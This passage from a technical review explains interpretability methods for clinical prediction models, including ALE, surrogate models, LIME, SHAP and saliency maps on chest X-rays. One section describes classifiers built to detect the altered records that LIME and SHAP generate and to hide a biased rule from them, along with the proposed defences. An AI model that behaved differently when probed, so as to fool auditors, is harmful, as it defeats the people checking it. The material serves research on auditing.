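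The first sum runs over the intervals up to the one containing v, and the second over the nₖ patients in interval k, which runs from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ. An 83-year-old patient's age might be changed to 80 or 85, but never to 20. Averaging the predictions for patients who really are 83 would also avoid impossible patients, but it would mix the effect of age with the effects of the illnesses that come with age. Taking the difference between predictions for the same patient removes most of that mixture.

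Apley tested accumulated local effects (ALE) plots on simulated data with two closely related variables, where the outcome was the first plus the square of the second. For a large decision tree, the ALE curves were close to the true effects, a line for the first variable and a parabola for the second. Partial dependence was badly off at the low end of the first variable because it used predictions for combinations of values that never occurred. ALE also needs fewer predictions. With 50 grid values per variable, a partial dependence plot for a pair of variables needs 2,500 predictions per patient, and an ALE plot needs four. For all 1,035 pairs and the 14,199 pneumonia patients, partial dependence would need about 37 billion predictions and ALE about 59 million.

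However, ALE does little to avoid implausible patients when a variable is yes/no. Asthma and pregnancy can only change from "no" to "yes" in one step, so there is no smaller change that would keep a male patient plausible when pregnancy is varied. ALE curves are also averages, so they can hide opposite effects, as partial dependence curves can. Apley works out both curves for a model that multiplies two variables with correlation ρ (both with mean 0 and variance 1). The partial dependence curve for the first variable, x, is flat, while its ALE curve is ρ(x² − 1), a parabola. He considers it unclear which is more meaningful, and advises against reading either without the plot for both variables together.

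ICE curves can show where a model is extrapolating. Goldstein and colleagues mark each patient's real value with a dot, so a reader can see how far a line extends from the data. In a random forest trained to predict diabetes in 332 Pima women, the predicted risk rose steeply with skin thickness for some patients and stayed flat for others. The steepest lines were mainly those of younger women, and at high thickness they were extrapolations.

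### Readable imitations of a black box

Another approach is to approximate the model with a simpler one that is easier to read. The analyst runs the black box on many patients, then trains a surrogate model, such as a small decision tree or a list of rules, to reproduce the black box's predictions rather than the real outcomes. Computer scientists were extracting rules from neural networks this way in the 1990s. Later work on distillation (training one model to imitate another) often uses richer surrogates. Tan and colleagues, for example, distilled neural networks into additive models, which sum a separate curve for each variable. Hooker and Mentch recommend distillation as one alternative to shuffling. The analyst can train the surrogate on real patients only, so the black box never has to make predictions for impossible ones, such as a pregnant man.

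Analysts usually judge a surrogate by how often it agrees with the black box, but a surrogate with a high agreement rate can still miss an important rule. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have asthma, and the black box labels all 50 "low risk" because of it. A surrogate that ignores asthma but otherwise matches the black box will, at worst, label all 50 "high risk". The two models still agree on the other 950 patients, or 95%. If the surrogate labels 30 of the patients with asthma "low risk" because of their other findings, agreement rises to 98%, but the surrogate still doesn't show the asthma rule.

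A surrogate can agree with the black box on 95% of patients and still miss any pattern that changes the label of up to one patient in 20. If one patient in 200 is pregnant, a surrogate could miss a pregnancy rule and still agree on 99.5% of patients. Comparing risk estimates instead of labels does not help much. If the black box's estimates have a standard deviation of ten points and asthma shifts them by six, a surrogate that gets everything right except asthma accounts for about 98% of their variance, assuming that asthma is unrelated to the other variables.

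An analyst can find this problem by examining where the two models disagree. In the worst case, they disagree on every patient with asthma, which would be obvious from computing agreement for that group alone. An analyst who does not know which group to check can train another small tree to predict where the models disagree. In this example, the tree would split on asthma immediately. If the data included only three pregnant patients, though, it would probably not detect disagreement about them.

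Correlated variables cause a subtler error. If most asthmatics also wheeze on examination, a surrogate may use wheezing to reproduce what the black box does with asthma. Its predictions will nearly match the black box's, but its rules will direct the reader to the wrong variable. Abgrall and colleagues warn more generally that an imitation may rely on different features from the original.

### What curves and rankings have revealed in hospital data

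The richest recent findings come from risk curves. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 1980s pneumonia records alongside three sets of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, together spanning about three decades. In the pneumonia data, the risk of death jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. It also rose steeply between blood urea nitrogen levels of 30 and 40, then levelled off. There is no physiological reason for risk to jump at round numbers, so Lengerich and colleagues attribute such jumps to doctors starting or intensifying treatment at memorable thresholds.

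Some risk curves fell where illness gets worse. In the newest intensive-care records, risk peaked at moderately raised creatinine, between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and fell at higher levels. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6, which fits the idea that the sickest patients did better because they were treated. Patients with sodium above 155 mEq/L died less often than those at 145, the upper edge of the healthy range. This is the same problem as with asthma, but in variables that almost every hospital model uses. In the pneumonia data, asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%. For a patient with an 11% risk, that is a drop to about 9%, or two percentage points, compared with six in the invented example.

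Lengerich and colleagues drew these curves from additive models, which people can read directly, rather than by applying partial dependence or ALE to a black box. They argue that any accurate model trained on the same records will have learned the sodium pattern. That is likely, since their additive models were about as accurate as neural networks and boosted trees, but it is still an inference, like the one about asthma and the 1990s network. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues found small jumps in pneumonia risk at ages 67 and 86, and similarly assumed that black boxes contain such jumps but nobody notices them.

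Whether a global method would reveal treatment thresholds depends partly on its settings. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, draws ALE curves with 20 intervals, each holding about 5% of the records. If fewer than 5% of patients have creatinine above 3, the peak and the fall beyond it both lie inside the last interval. ALE compares only the two ends of that interval, so the curve could miss the reversal. An auditor looking for treatment thresholds would want narrower intervals near the extremes, though these would make the estimates noisier.

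In *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2020) trained a neural network on everything that staff had recorded about more than 21,000 intensive-care stays, without selecting or cleaning the variables. Dividing the measurements into ranges gave them 31,913 possible inputs. The network reached an AUC of 0.85 after 48 hours. It also learned a weight for each input, so the inputs could be ranked without any shuffling. The ranking showed that a priest's visit, instructions about resuscitation and the assignment of consent to a next of kin were all strong predictors of death.

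These entries record that doctors or relatives already expected the patient to die, not what caused the death, so the network partly repeats their judgement. Shuffling the priest entry might well have failed to show its importance, because the three entries tend to occur together and a model that loses one can still use the other two. The 31,913 inputs also form about 509 million pairs, too many to check fully for interactions. Deasy and colleagues could not explain why, for one patient in an hour with only six readings, the ranking gave priority to an entry recording no known drug allergies.

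They suggest that a clinician could skip such tautologies in the ranking. That makes the ranking more useful but doesn't change the prediction. A doctor who ignores the priest's visit in the ranking still sees a risk estimate that includes it, and the estimate will be too low for a dying patient whose family did not ask for a priest.

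## Explaining one patient's prediction with LIME and SHAP

Clinical papers routinely use two local attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, often side by side, to explain why a particular patient got a low score. Risk curves and rankings do not explain individual scores.

### Fitting a simple model around one patient

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on the idea that a complicated model may be nearly linear close to one patient, even if no simple formula describes it everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

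1. Make several thousand altered copies of the patient's record by changing some of the values at random.
2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by how close it is to the real record.
4. Choose a small number of features, K, and fit a linear model to the black box's predictions, using only those features and the weights from step 3.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. The fit minimises

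Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies z, f is the black box, g is the linear model, x is the patient's record and D is a measure of distance. The kernel width σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as its distance from x grows.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. Relying on such a word is a shortcut, like relying on a hospital's tag on an X-ray, and it could not be detected from the test score.

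The user of LIME has to make several choices that can change the explanation, and the kernel width is probably the most troublesome. Suppose a black box has learned the creatinine curve from the Boston intensive-care records, in which risk peaks between 3 and 5 mg/dL and then falls, and a patient's creatinine is 6. With a narrow kernel, only copies with similar levels count, and LIME gives creatinine a negative slope, meaning that higher creatinine lowers the predicted risk. With a wide kernel, copies between 1 and 5 count too, and the slope can turn positive. Each slope describes the model over its own range, but only the narrow kernel reveals the harmful pattern of predicted risk falling at high creatinine levels. *Green LIME* (2025) also warns that different kernel widths can produce conflicting results.

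The explanation also depends on K, the number of features the user asks for. If K is five and asthma has the sixth-largest coefficient, the explanation leaves asthma out. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly curved even near the patient. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

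### Sharing out a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players and applied it to a model's features. They called the method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley.

Imagine filling in a patient's record one feature at a time. While the record is blank, the best estimate is the model's average prediction. Each entry moves the estimate, and the complete record gives the patient's actual prediction. The size of each move depends on the order, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average move over all possible orders:

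φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values have three properties at once:

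- Local accuracy: the attributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average.
- Missingness: an absent feature gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

Consistency is easy to violate. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, describe a tree that outputs 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 20, and each symptom gets a Shapley value of 30 for a patient with both. Adding 10 points for any patient with a cough raises the cough's value to 35. But an older method that follows the tree's splits lowers the cough's share from 40 to 25, because the new tree splits on cough first.

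The formula is expensive. The 46 variables in the pneumonia data form about 70 trillion sets. KernelSHAP, which works on any model, runs the black box on a sample of these sets and fills in absent features with values from a group of background patients. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, much as LIME does, but a set of s features gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights and all the sets, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With a sample they are estimates. Sets with very few or very many features count most: among 46 variables, a set of one has a weight of about 0.02 and a set of 23 about 10⁻¹⁴.

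TreeSHAP needs no sampling, but works only on decision trees and ensembles of them. It runs the patient's record through each tree. At a split on a present feature, it follows the branch that matches the record. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches, weighted by how many training patients went each way. Repeating this for every set of present features would take time proportional to T × L × 2^M, for M features and T trees with up to L leaves each. Lundberg and colleagues instead track what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each leaf, which takes time proportional to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the trees. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced D² to D.

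The original version of TreeSHAP explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth ten in 0.08 seconds. At that speed, an auditor could explain the predictions for all 14,199 pneumonia inpatients in about 19 minutes. This is much safer than reading a sample, which can miss rare groups of patients. If one patient in 200 is pregnant, a random sample of 100 explanations will include no pregnant patients about 61% of the time.

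### Asthma and the inhaler

Neither the formula nor its three properties define what it means for a feature to be absent, and the choice of definition can completely change the explanation. Suppose a model outputs log-odds of −1 (a 27% risk) for patients with asthma and 0 (a 50% risk) for everyone else. In the hospital's records, 10% of patients have asthma, and exactly the same patients have an inhaler prescription. The model does not use the inhaler column. Its average output is −0.1, and its output for a patient with both entries is −1, so the explanation must divide the difference of −0.9 among the features.

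With independent filling-in, the analyst replaces absent entries with those of randomly drawn patients, whatever the present entries are. With conditional filling-in, the analyst draws only from patients who match the present entries. The expected outputs are:

| Entries present | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Asthma | −1 | −1 |
| Inhaler | −0.1 | −1 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

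Under independent filling-in, adding asthma moves the output from −0.1 to −1 whether it comes first or second, so asthma gets −0.9 and the inhaler gets 0. Under conditional filling-in, everyone with an inhaler has asthma, so whichever entry comes first moves the output by −0.9 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets −0.45. Both pairs of values add up to −0.9, so a correct total is no evidence that an explanation has credited the right feature.

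The independent answer is true of the model's computation, since changing the inhaler entry alone never changes the output. The conditional answer is true of the information in the records, because someone who knows only that the patient has an inhaler can predict the output as well as someone who knows about the asthma. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe the choice this way in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and argue that it should depend on the purpose. In one of their examples, a linear model predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional filling-in also gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use.

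An auditor who wants to know what a model does with each entry needs independent filling-in. Conditional filling-in can also spread the effect of a dangerous rule across many columns. If nine other columns coincided with asthma, such as a steroid prescription and a visit to a lung clinic, each of the ten would get −0.09, and a reader might skip them all. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling-in and used independent filling-in as an approximation because it is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a nearly identical example to argue that independent filling-in is the right method.

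One drawback is that the third row of the table requires the model's output for patients who have an inhaler but no asthma, and the hospital has none. This does no harm here because the model is so simple. But a neural network would have to extrapolate, as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out, and its output for such patients could be almost anything.

Conditional filling-in is useful for finding stand-ins. Suppose the team deletes the asthma column and retrains, and the new model uses the inhaler instead. Independent filling-in gives asthma a value of zero because it is no longer an input. A conditional explanation that still includes asthma gives it −0.45, which shows that the model still predicts low risk for asthmatics. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional filling-in this way to detect bias, although they note that simply checking correlations can also find stand-ins.

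SHAP values also depend on the baseline. If the background patients all came from an asthma clinic, the average output would be −1 and SHAP would give asthma 0, even though the model would be using it exactly as before. LIME would probably give asthma −1 and the inhaler 0, because it measures the slope of the model's output near the patient, which doesn't depend on an average.

### Different runs and different methods

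LIME makes its altered copies at random and KernelSHAP samples its sets at random, so a second run on the same patient can give a different explanation. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that ten runs of TreeSHAP gave identical results, while KernelSHAP's results had a variance of 0.007 between runs, compared with 0.145 between different models. But *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated runs on one prediction could change which features ranked highest, even when the model was very confident. A newer sampling method reduced the variation in the attributions' size, but their ranks remained about as unstable as with random sampling.

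If two features have attributions of −0.31 and −0.29, a tiny error can swap their order, and a doctor who sees only the top feature will get a different explanation. Fixing the random seed makes the explanation repeatable but not more accurate. A better precaution is to run the method with several seeds and treat any difference no larger than the variation between runs as noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) does this when comparing SHAP and LIME.

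More sampling does not remove the disagreement between methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use a model's gradients (how fast its output changes with each input). The researchers either ran the sampling methods until their results stabilized or used far more samples than usual. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that records seven features of each American criminal defendant, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

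Some measures overstate how well explanation methods agree. Krishna and colleagues found relatively high overlap between the top five features that different methods chose on COMPAS, but the dataset has only seven features, so two random selections of five would share 71% on average. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, however, on images that the researchers had divided into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

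In interviews, 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often run into conflicting explanations. The same researchers showed people such explanations in a separate study, and 86% of the responses indicated that people either used an arbitrary rule to resolve the conflict, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

Explanations of clinical models show similar conflicts. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease. They may have differed partly because the study compared SHAP rankings across many patients with a LIME explanation for one representative patient. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest rank correlation between any two of SHAP, LIME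 and permutation importance was 0.11. Permutation importance measures lost accuracy rather than a change in one prediction, so there was little reason to expect it to match the other two.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which method is correct is usually the wrong question, because each defines importance differently. They cite a proof that no method can meet a short list of reasonable requirements at once. They propose that researchers report their assumptions with the result, including the baseline and how absent features are filled in. That would explain many disagreements, but it would not help a doctor whose screen shows asthma raising the risk by one method and lowering it by another, if the screen doesn't state what either method compares the patient with.

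### Models built to hide a rule

LIME and KernelSHAP both test a model on altered records, many of which could not belong to a real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this to build classifiers that conceal what they do. Each contained a biased rule, a harmless rule and a detector that chose between them:

output = biased rule, if the record looks real; harmless rule, otherwise

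On COMPAS, for example, the biased rule labelled defendants high risk if they were African American and low risk otherwise. The harmless rule used one or two invented features unrelated to race. The detector was a random forest that Slack and colleagues had trained to tell real records from ones altered the way LIME or SHAP alters them. They repeated the experiment with crime rates in 1,994 American communities, again hiding race, and with 1,000 German loan applicants, hiding gender. The results with one harmless feature were:

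| Data | LIME explanations misled | SHAP explanations misled | Agreement with the biased rule (version built against SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | 80% |

An explanation counts as misled if a harmless feature replaced race or gender as the most important one. The classifiers built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased rule on every held-out record. Those built to fool SHAP had to depart from the rule on some records, up to a quarter of them in the communities data. With two harmless features, the share of misled SHAP explanations fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on the communities data. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so comparing the two methods offers some protection.

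A supplier could hide the asthma rule in the same way, with a model that applies the rule to real patients but ignores asthma in altered records. Such fraud may be rare in medicine, but an honestly trained network may also behave differently on altered records that describe impossible patients, because its training did not constrain its predictions for them.

The defences proposed since then are hard to judge. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) closely reproduced the COMPAS results, then multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The combination identified the biased feature in over 80% of cases until the detector was fairly accurate (an F1 score of about 0.75, where 1 is perfect), after which its success rate declined gradually. They acknowledge that they did not test the combination against a classifier built to fool it. Multiplying can also make a protective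 feature look harmful. In the inhaler example, asthma has a LIME value of −1 and a SHAP value of −0.9, so their product is +0.9. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tests a new explanation method on the same three data sets, again with classifiers designed to mislead LIME and SHAP. Surviving those attacks is weak evidence that the new method would resist one designed against it.

### Explanatory inversion

Even without deception, an explanation can go wrong by crediting a feature that merely tracks the model's output. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, call this explanatory inversion. They trained models on six features, of which only two affected the outcome. At test time they replaced one of the four irrelevant features with a noisy copy of the outcome and checked whether the explanations changed. They combined two measurements into an inversion score,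 where 0 is best and 100 is worst. For a neural network, the replacement raised the score from 25.7 to 42.3 with SHAP and from 26.8 to 43.6 with LIME.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. One component of the score is faithfulness, and its formula, as printed, multiplies each attribution, including its sign, by the absolute change in output when the analyst masks that feature. If masking asthma means setting it to "no", the correct explanation of the inhaler patient (−0.9 and 0) would score −1 for faithfulness, and the same explanation with the sign reversed would score a perfect 1. A more direct measure, the similarity between the attributions and the features' known importance, fell only from 88.4% to 83.3% for SHAP.

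The cause is also uncertain. Exact Shapley values computed with independent filling-in give zero attribution to any input the model does not use. But the irrelevant features were present as noise during training, so the network may have learned to use them slightly. If it did, some of their attribution was correct. The proposed remedy slightly perturbs each feature several times and shrinks unstable attributions. It reduced the average rise in the inversion score by only 1.8 percentage points, and for LIME on a random forest the rise grew from 17.5 to 19.7.

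### Misreadings in clinical papers

Papers often describe an attribution as if it were an effect on the patient. *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* explains one prediction by saying that a patient's excellent kidney filtration rate provides "strong protection" against the disease. But a normal filtration rate is a sign that the kidneys are working, and doctors use it to rule the disease out. By the same reasoning, an attribution of −0.9 for asthma would mean that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. Janzing and colleagues treat a model's inputs as causes of the model's output, but make no claim about causes in the world.

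Readers can easily go on to treat attributions as advice. Chen and colleagues tested a similar use for loans by changing applicants' features to average values, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when SHAP used independent rather than conditional filling-in. Lowering the prediction could help an applicant, because the bank decides by it, but may not improve a patient's outcome. For example, a model that had learned the sodium pattern in the intensive-care records would lower its estimate if a patient's sodium rose far above the healthy range, but no doctor should raise sodium for that reason. Brankovic and colleagues warn that SHAP and LIME cannot reliably guide decisions in intensive care, where vital signs are closely related. They also note that length of stay may predict deterioration, but clinicians cannot act on it.

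The size of an attribution in log-odds is easy to misread. A shift of −1 lowers one patient's risk by 23 percentage points, from 50% to 27%, but lowers another's by only seven, from 11% to about 4%. A chart of SHAP values would show bars of the same length for both patients.

Researchers may also take agreement between methods as proof. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* found that SHAP and LIME chose the same top three features (the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age) and concluded that these were "indisputably the core predictors". This agreement is reasonable evidence about that one model, though weaker than it looks, because both methods rely on altered records and can share errors. It is much weaker evidence about heart failure. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) compared logistic regressions that differed only in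 how strongly training penalised large weights, and found that explanations differed between equally accurate models. SHAP always gives the same explanation for the same logistic regression, so the differences came from the models.

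## Heat maps on medical images

An attribution method applied to a patient record gives a score to each named column, such as "asthma". An X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 inputs, and a single pixel means nothing on its own. Attribution methods for images therefore display their scores as a colour overlay, called a heat map or saliency map, and the reader has to work out what the coloured regions contain. LIME and SHAP can produce these overlays, but they are slow on images, and much medical work instead uses methods based on a network's gradients.

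### Three ways to compute a map

The simplest is a plain gradient map. The analyst runs the image through the network, takes the score for one finding, such as the log-odds of pneumonia, and calculates how fast that score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

gradient mapᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

Here f is the score, x is the image and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. This map can miss a feature whose effect on the score has reached its maximum. Suppose a pixel in a hospital's marker adds 8 points to the score per unit of brightness, up to a maximum of 4 points, and the pixel is fully bright (brightness 1). Changing its brightness slightly does not change the score, so the gradient is zero and the map leaves the pixel uncoloured, even though it contributed 4 points.

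Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, x′, to the real one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the baseline gradually turns into the real image. If the baseline is black, the marker's pixel has a slope of 8 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its attribution is 4. The attributions of all pixels add up to the difference between the real image's score and the baseline's. Software approximates the integral in steps. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) used 64 to 512 steps per mammogram, aiming to get within 5% of the correct total.

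The baseline matters as much here as it does for SHAP. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, whatever the network does with it. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so a pocket of air around a collapsed lung would get little colour even if the network relied on it, while a bright white letter in the corner could get a lot. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used a variant called Expected Gradients, which averages the result over many baselines. The baselines were X-rays of patients without COVID-19, and using images from another hospital system instead produced similar maps.

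Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network rather than on the pixels. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters, and each filter's responses form a grid, called a channel. The grids shrink from layer to layer. The method has four steps:

1. Take the channels Aₖ from the last convolutional layer.
2. For each channel, average the gradient of the finding's score over the grid. This average is the channel's weight, αₖ.
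3. Multiply each channel by its weight and add up the results.
4. Set negative values to zero and stretch the grid to the size of the image.

As a formula, before stretching:

Grad-CAM(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v))

The map is coarse because the grid in the network's last layer is small. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a chest X-ray network whose last layer had 1,024 channels of only 10 by 10 cells. If the X-ray covers 40 cm, each cell covers 4 cm, which is wider than any lung nodule, since radiologists call anything over 3 cm a mass. The smooth edges of the coloured blobs come from stretching the grid to fit the X-ray and carry no extra information.

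Step 4 can also hide a safety problem. Suppose a network has learned to treat one hospital's marker as evidence against pneumonia, much as the pneumonia models treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. The marker's contribution is negative, so the usual Grad-CAM map for pneumonia leaves it out. An auditor would have to plot the negative values separately to see it.

Vision transformers, a newer type of network, need a different procedure. They cut the image into patches, repeatedly exchange information among them, and usually make the prediction from one extra element that collects information from all the patches. The analyst has to choose which layer to take the grid from. Chapagai and colleagues used the last block of a transformer with 20 by 20 patches. This grid was finer, but the maps were less specific, and in many of them the colour was spread almost evenly across the image. The amount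 of colour on the chest also correlated poorly with the same measure for LIME and SHAP (0.08 to 0.22), while LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well with each other (0.51 to 0.62).

That agreement may partly reflect shared errors. The LIME maps came from blacking out regions of the image, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, recommends against replacing patches with a fixed value when testing transformers. An analyst can instead block the transformer's attention to a patch, which excludes the patch completely without making the model process an unnatural black area. Few medical imaging studies use this method yet.

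### COVID-19 detectors and the markers on X-rays

Heat maps helped expose a serious fault in the COVID-19 detectors of 2020. Many research groups had reported networks that recognised the disease on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way to find out what they relied on. Their first collection combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital with 408 positive ones from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Because the positive and negative images came from different sources, any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label. The second collection was meant to reduce this problem by taking both kinds of image from the Valencia region of Spain.

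DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on held-out images from its own collection and measured AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995. On the other collection, these fell to 0.76 and 0.70, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance. Simpler models lost as much, and counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray did not close the gap either.

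The heat maps suggested what the networks were using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the laterality marker, the letter that marks the patient's left or right side. The style of this marker differed between the sources. The maps also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and arrows drawn on the published figures. In one positive X-ray, the strongest colour was in the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

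As a second check, DeGrave and colleagues trained an image-generating network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and the reverse. The network changed the opacity of the lungs, as the disease would, but it also frequently added or removed markers and changed the borders. It learns whatever separates the two groups of images, so its changes may not match what a detector uses, but the detectors did reliably assign the altered images to their new class.

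The most convincing evidence came from editing the images. The researchers swapped the markers on one positive and one negative patient's X-rays. The negative patient's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four raised the score more. The positive patient's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of almost 99%. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the score.

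This discovery was easier than most. A letter in the corner is small, visible and easy to name, cut out and swap, and any radiologist knows that it has nothing to do with a viral infection. The researchers also already had good reason to suspect the data, because of how the collections had been assembled and because of earlier work on pneumonia. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) had shown that ranking patients only by their hospital system's average pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on pooled X-rays from two systems.

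The fall in AUC had already shown that something was wrong, and the maps helped identify what. This is useful because a team that knows about the markers can collect better data. But DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can detect a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones, so a detector that uses these cues could keep part of its score in an external test. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 of earlier pneumonia patients, and describes the findings of DeGrave and colleagues as supporting its own observations.

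### Whether a map depends on what the network learned

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic check on heat maps. The analyst replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and computes the map again. This removes whatever the network learned about disease, so the new map should look very different. If it hardly changes, the method is mostly responding to the image, for instance by tracing its outlines. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* summarises their finding that some methods can be insensitive to the network's weights or to the labels it was trained on.

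Grad-CAM passed this check in the study by Chapagai and colleagues. After they randomised only the final layer, the new maps had an average rank correlation with the originals of 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer. Passing shows that the maps depend on the model's weights, but they could still highlight the wrong regions.

A more demanding test removes the pixels that the map ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. The choice of replacement matters, because a black or grey patch may disturb the network simply because it is unusual. Jaheen filled in the missing pixels from their neighbours, removing between 1% and 20% of the breast in mammograms. In 94% to 99% of the mammograms, the score for cancer fell more when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first than when the lowest-ranked were. By this standard, the maps were at least partly faithful.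 *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* also cites a stricter version, in which researchers retrained the network after removing the top-ranked features. In that test, several attribution methods did little better than random rankings.

### Whether a map points at the disease

Most tests on medical images instead check whether the colour falls where a radiologist would point. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others marked the same X-rays as a human comparison. The study used two scores. The hit rate is the share of maps whose strongest point falls inside the outline. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

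Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its hit rate averaged 29% lower than the radiologists' and its IoU 27% lower. Its hit rate was significantly lower on seven of the ten findings, with the largest gap, 66%, for lung lesions. It had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings with diffuse outlines, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and consolidation. Radiologists also disagree with each other about outlines, and their highest average IoU was 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

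The maps did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular, as expected from such a coarse grid. When a finding appeared in several places, Grad-CAM often produced one large blob covering all of them. Maps were somewhat better when the network was more confident (a rank correlation of 0.29 across all findings). These figures probably overstate how well the maps perform, because the main comparison left out X-rays on which the network had missed the finding, and each map was an average over several versions of the network. Maps from a single version had a lower IoU for every finding.

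Heat maps can have a low hit rate and still be faithful to the network. For support devices such as catheters and pacemakers, the network had an AUC of 0.97, but Grad-CAM's hit rate was only 36%, while the radiologists' was above 90%. The network may have identified these patients by something other than the device, in which case the map correctly highlighted another area. Or it may have used the device, but Grad-CAM's grid was too coarse to trace a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues conclude that poor localisation could be the fault of the network, the method or both, and that their data cannot distinguish these possibilities.

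A high hit rate is ambiguous too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead. The tube often lies next to the trapped air, and one Grad-CAM cell can cover both. The map would then count as a hit even though the network would miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

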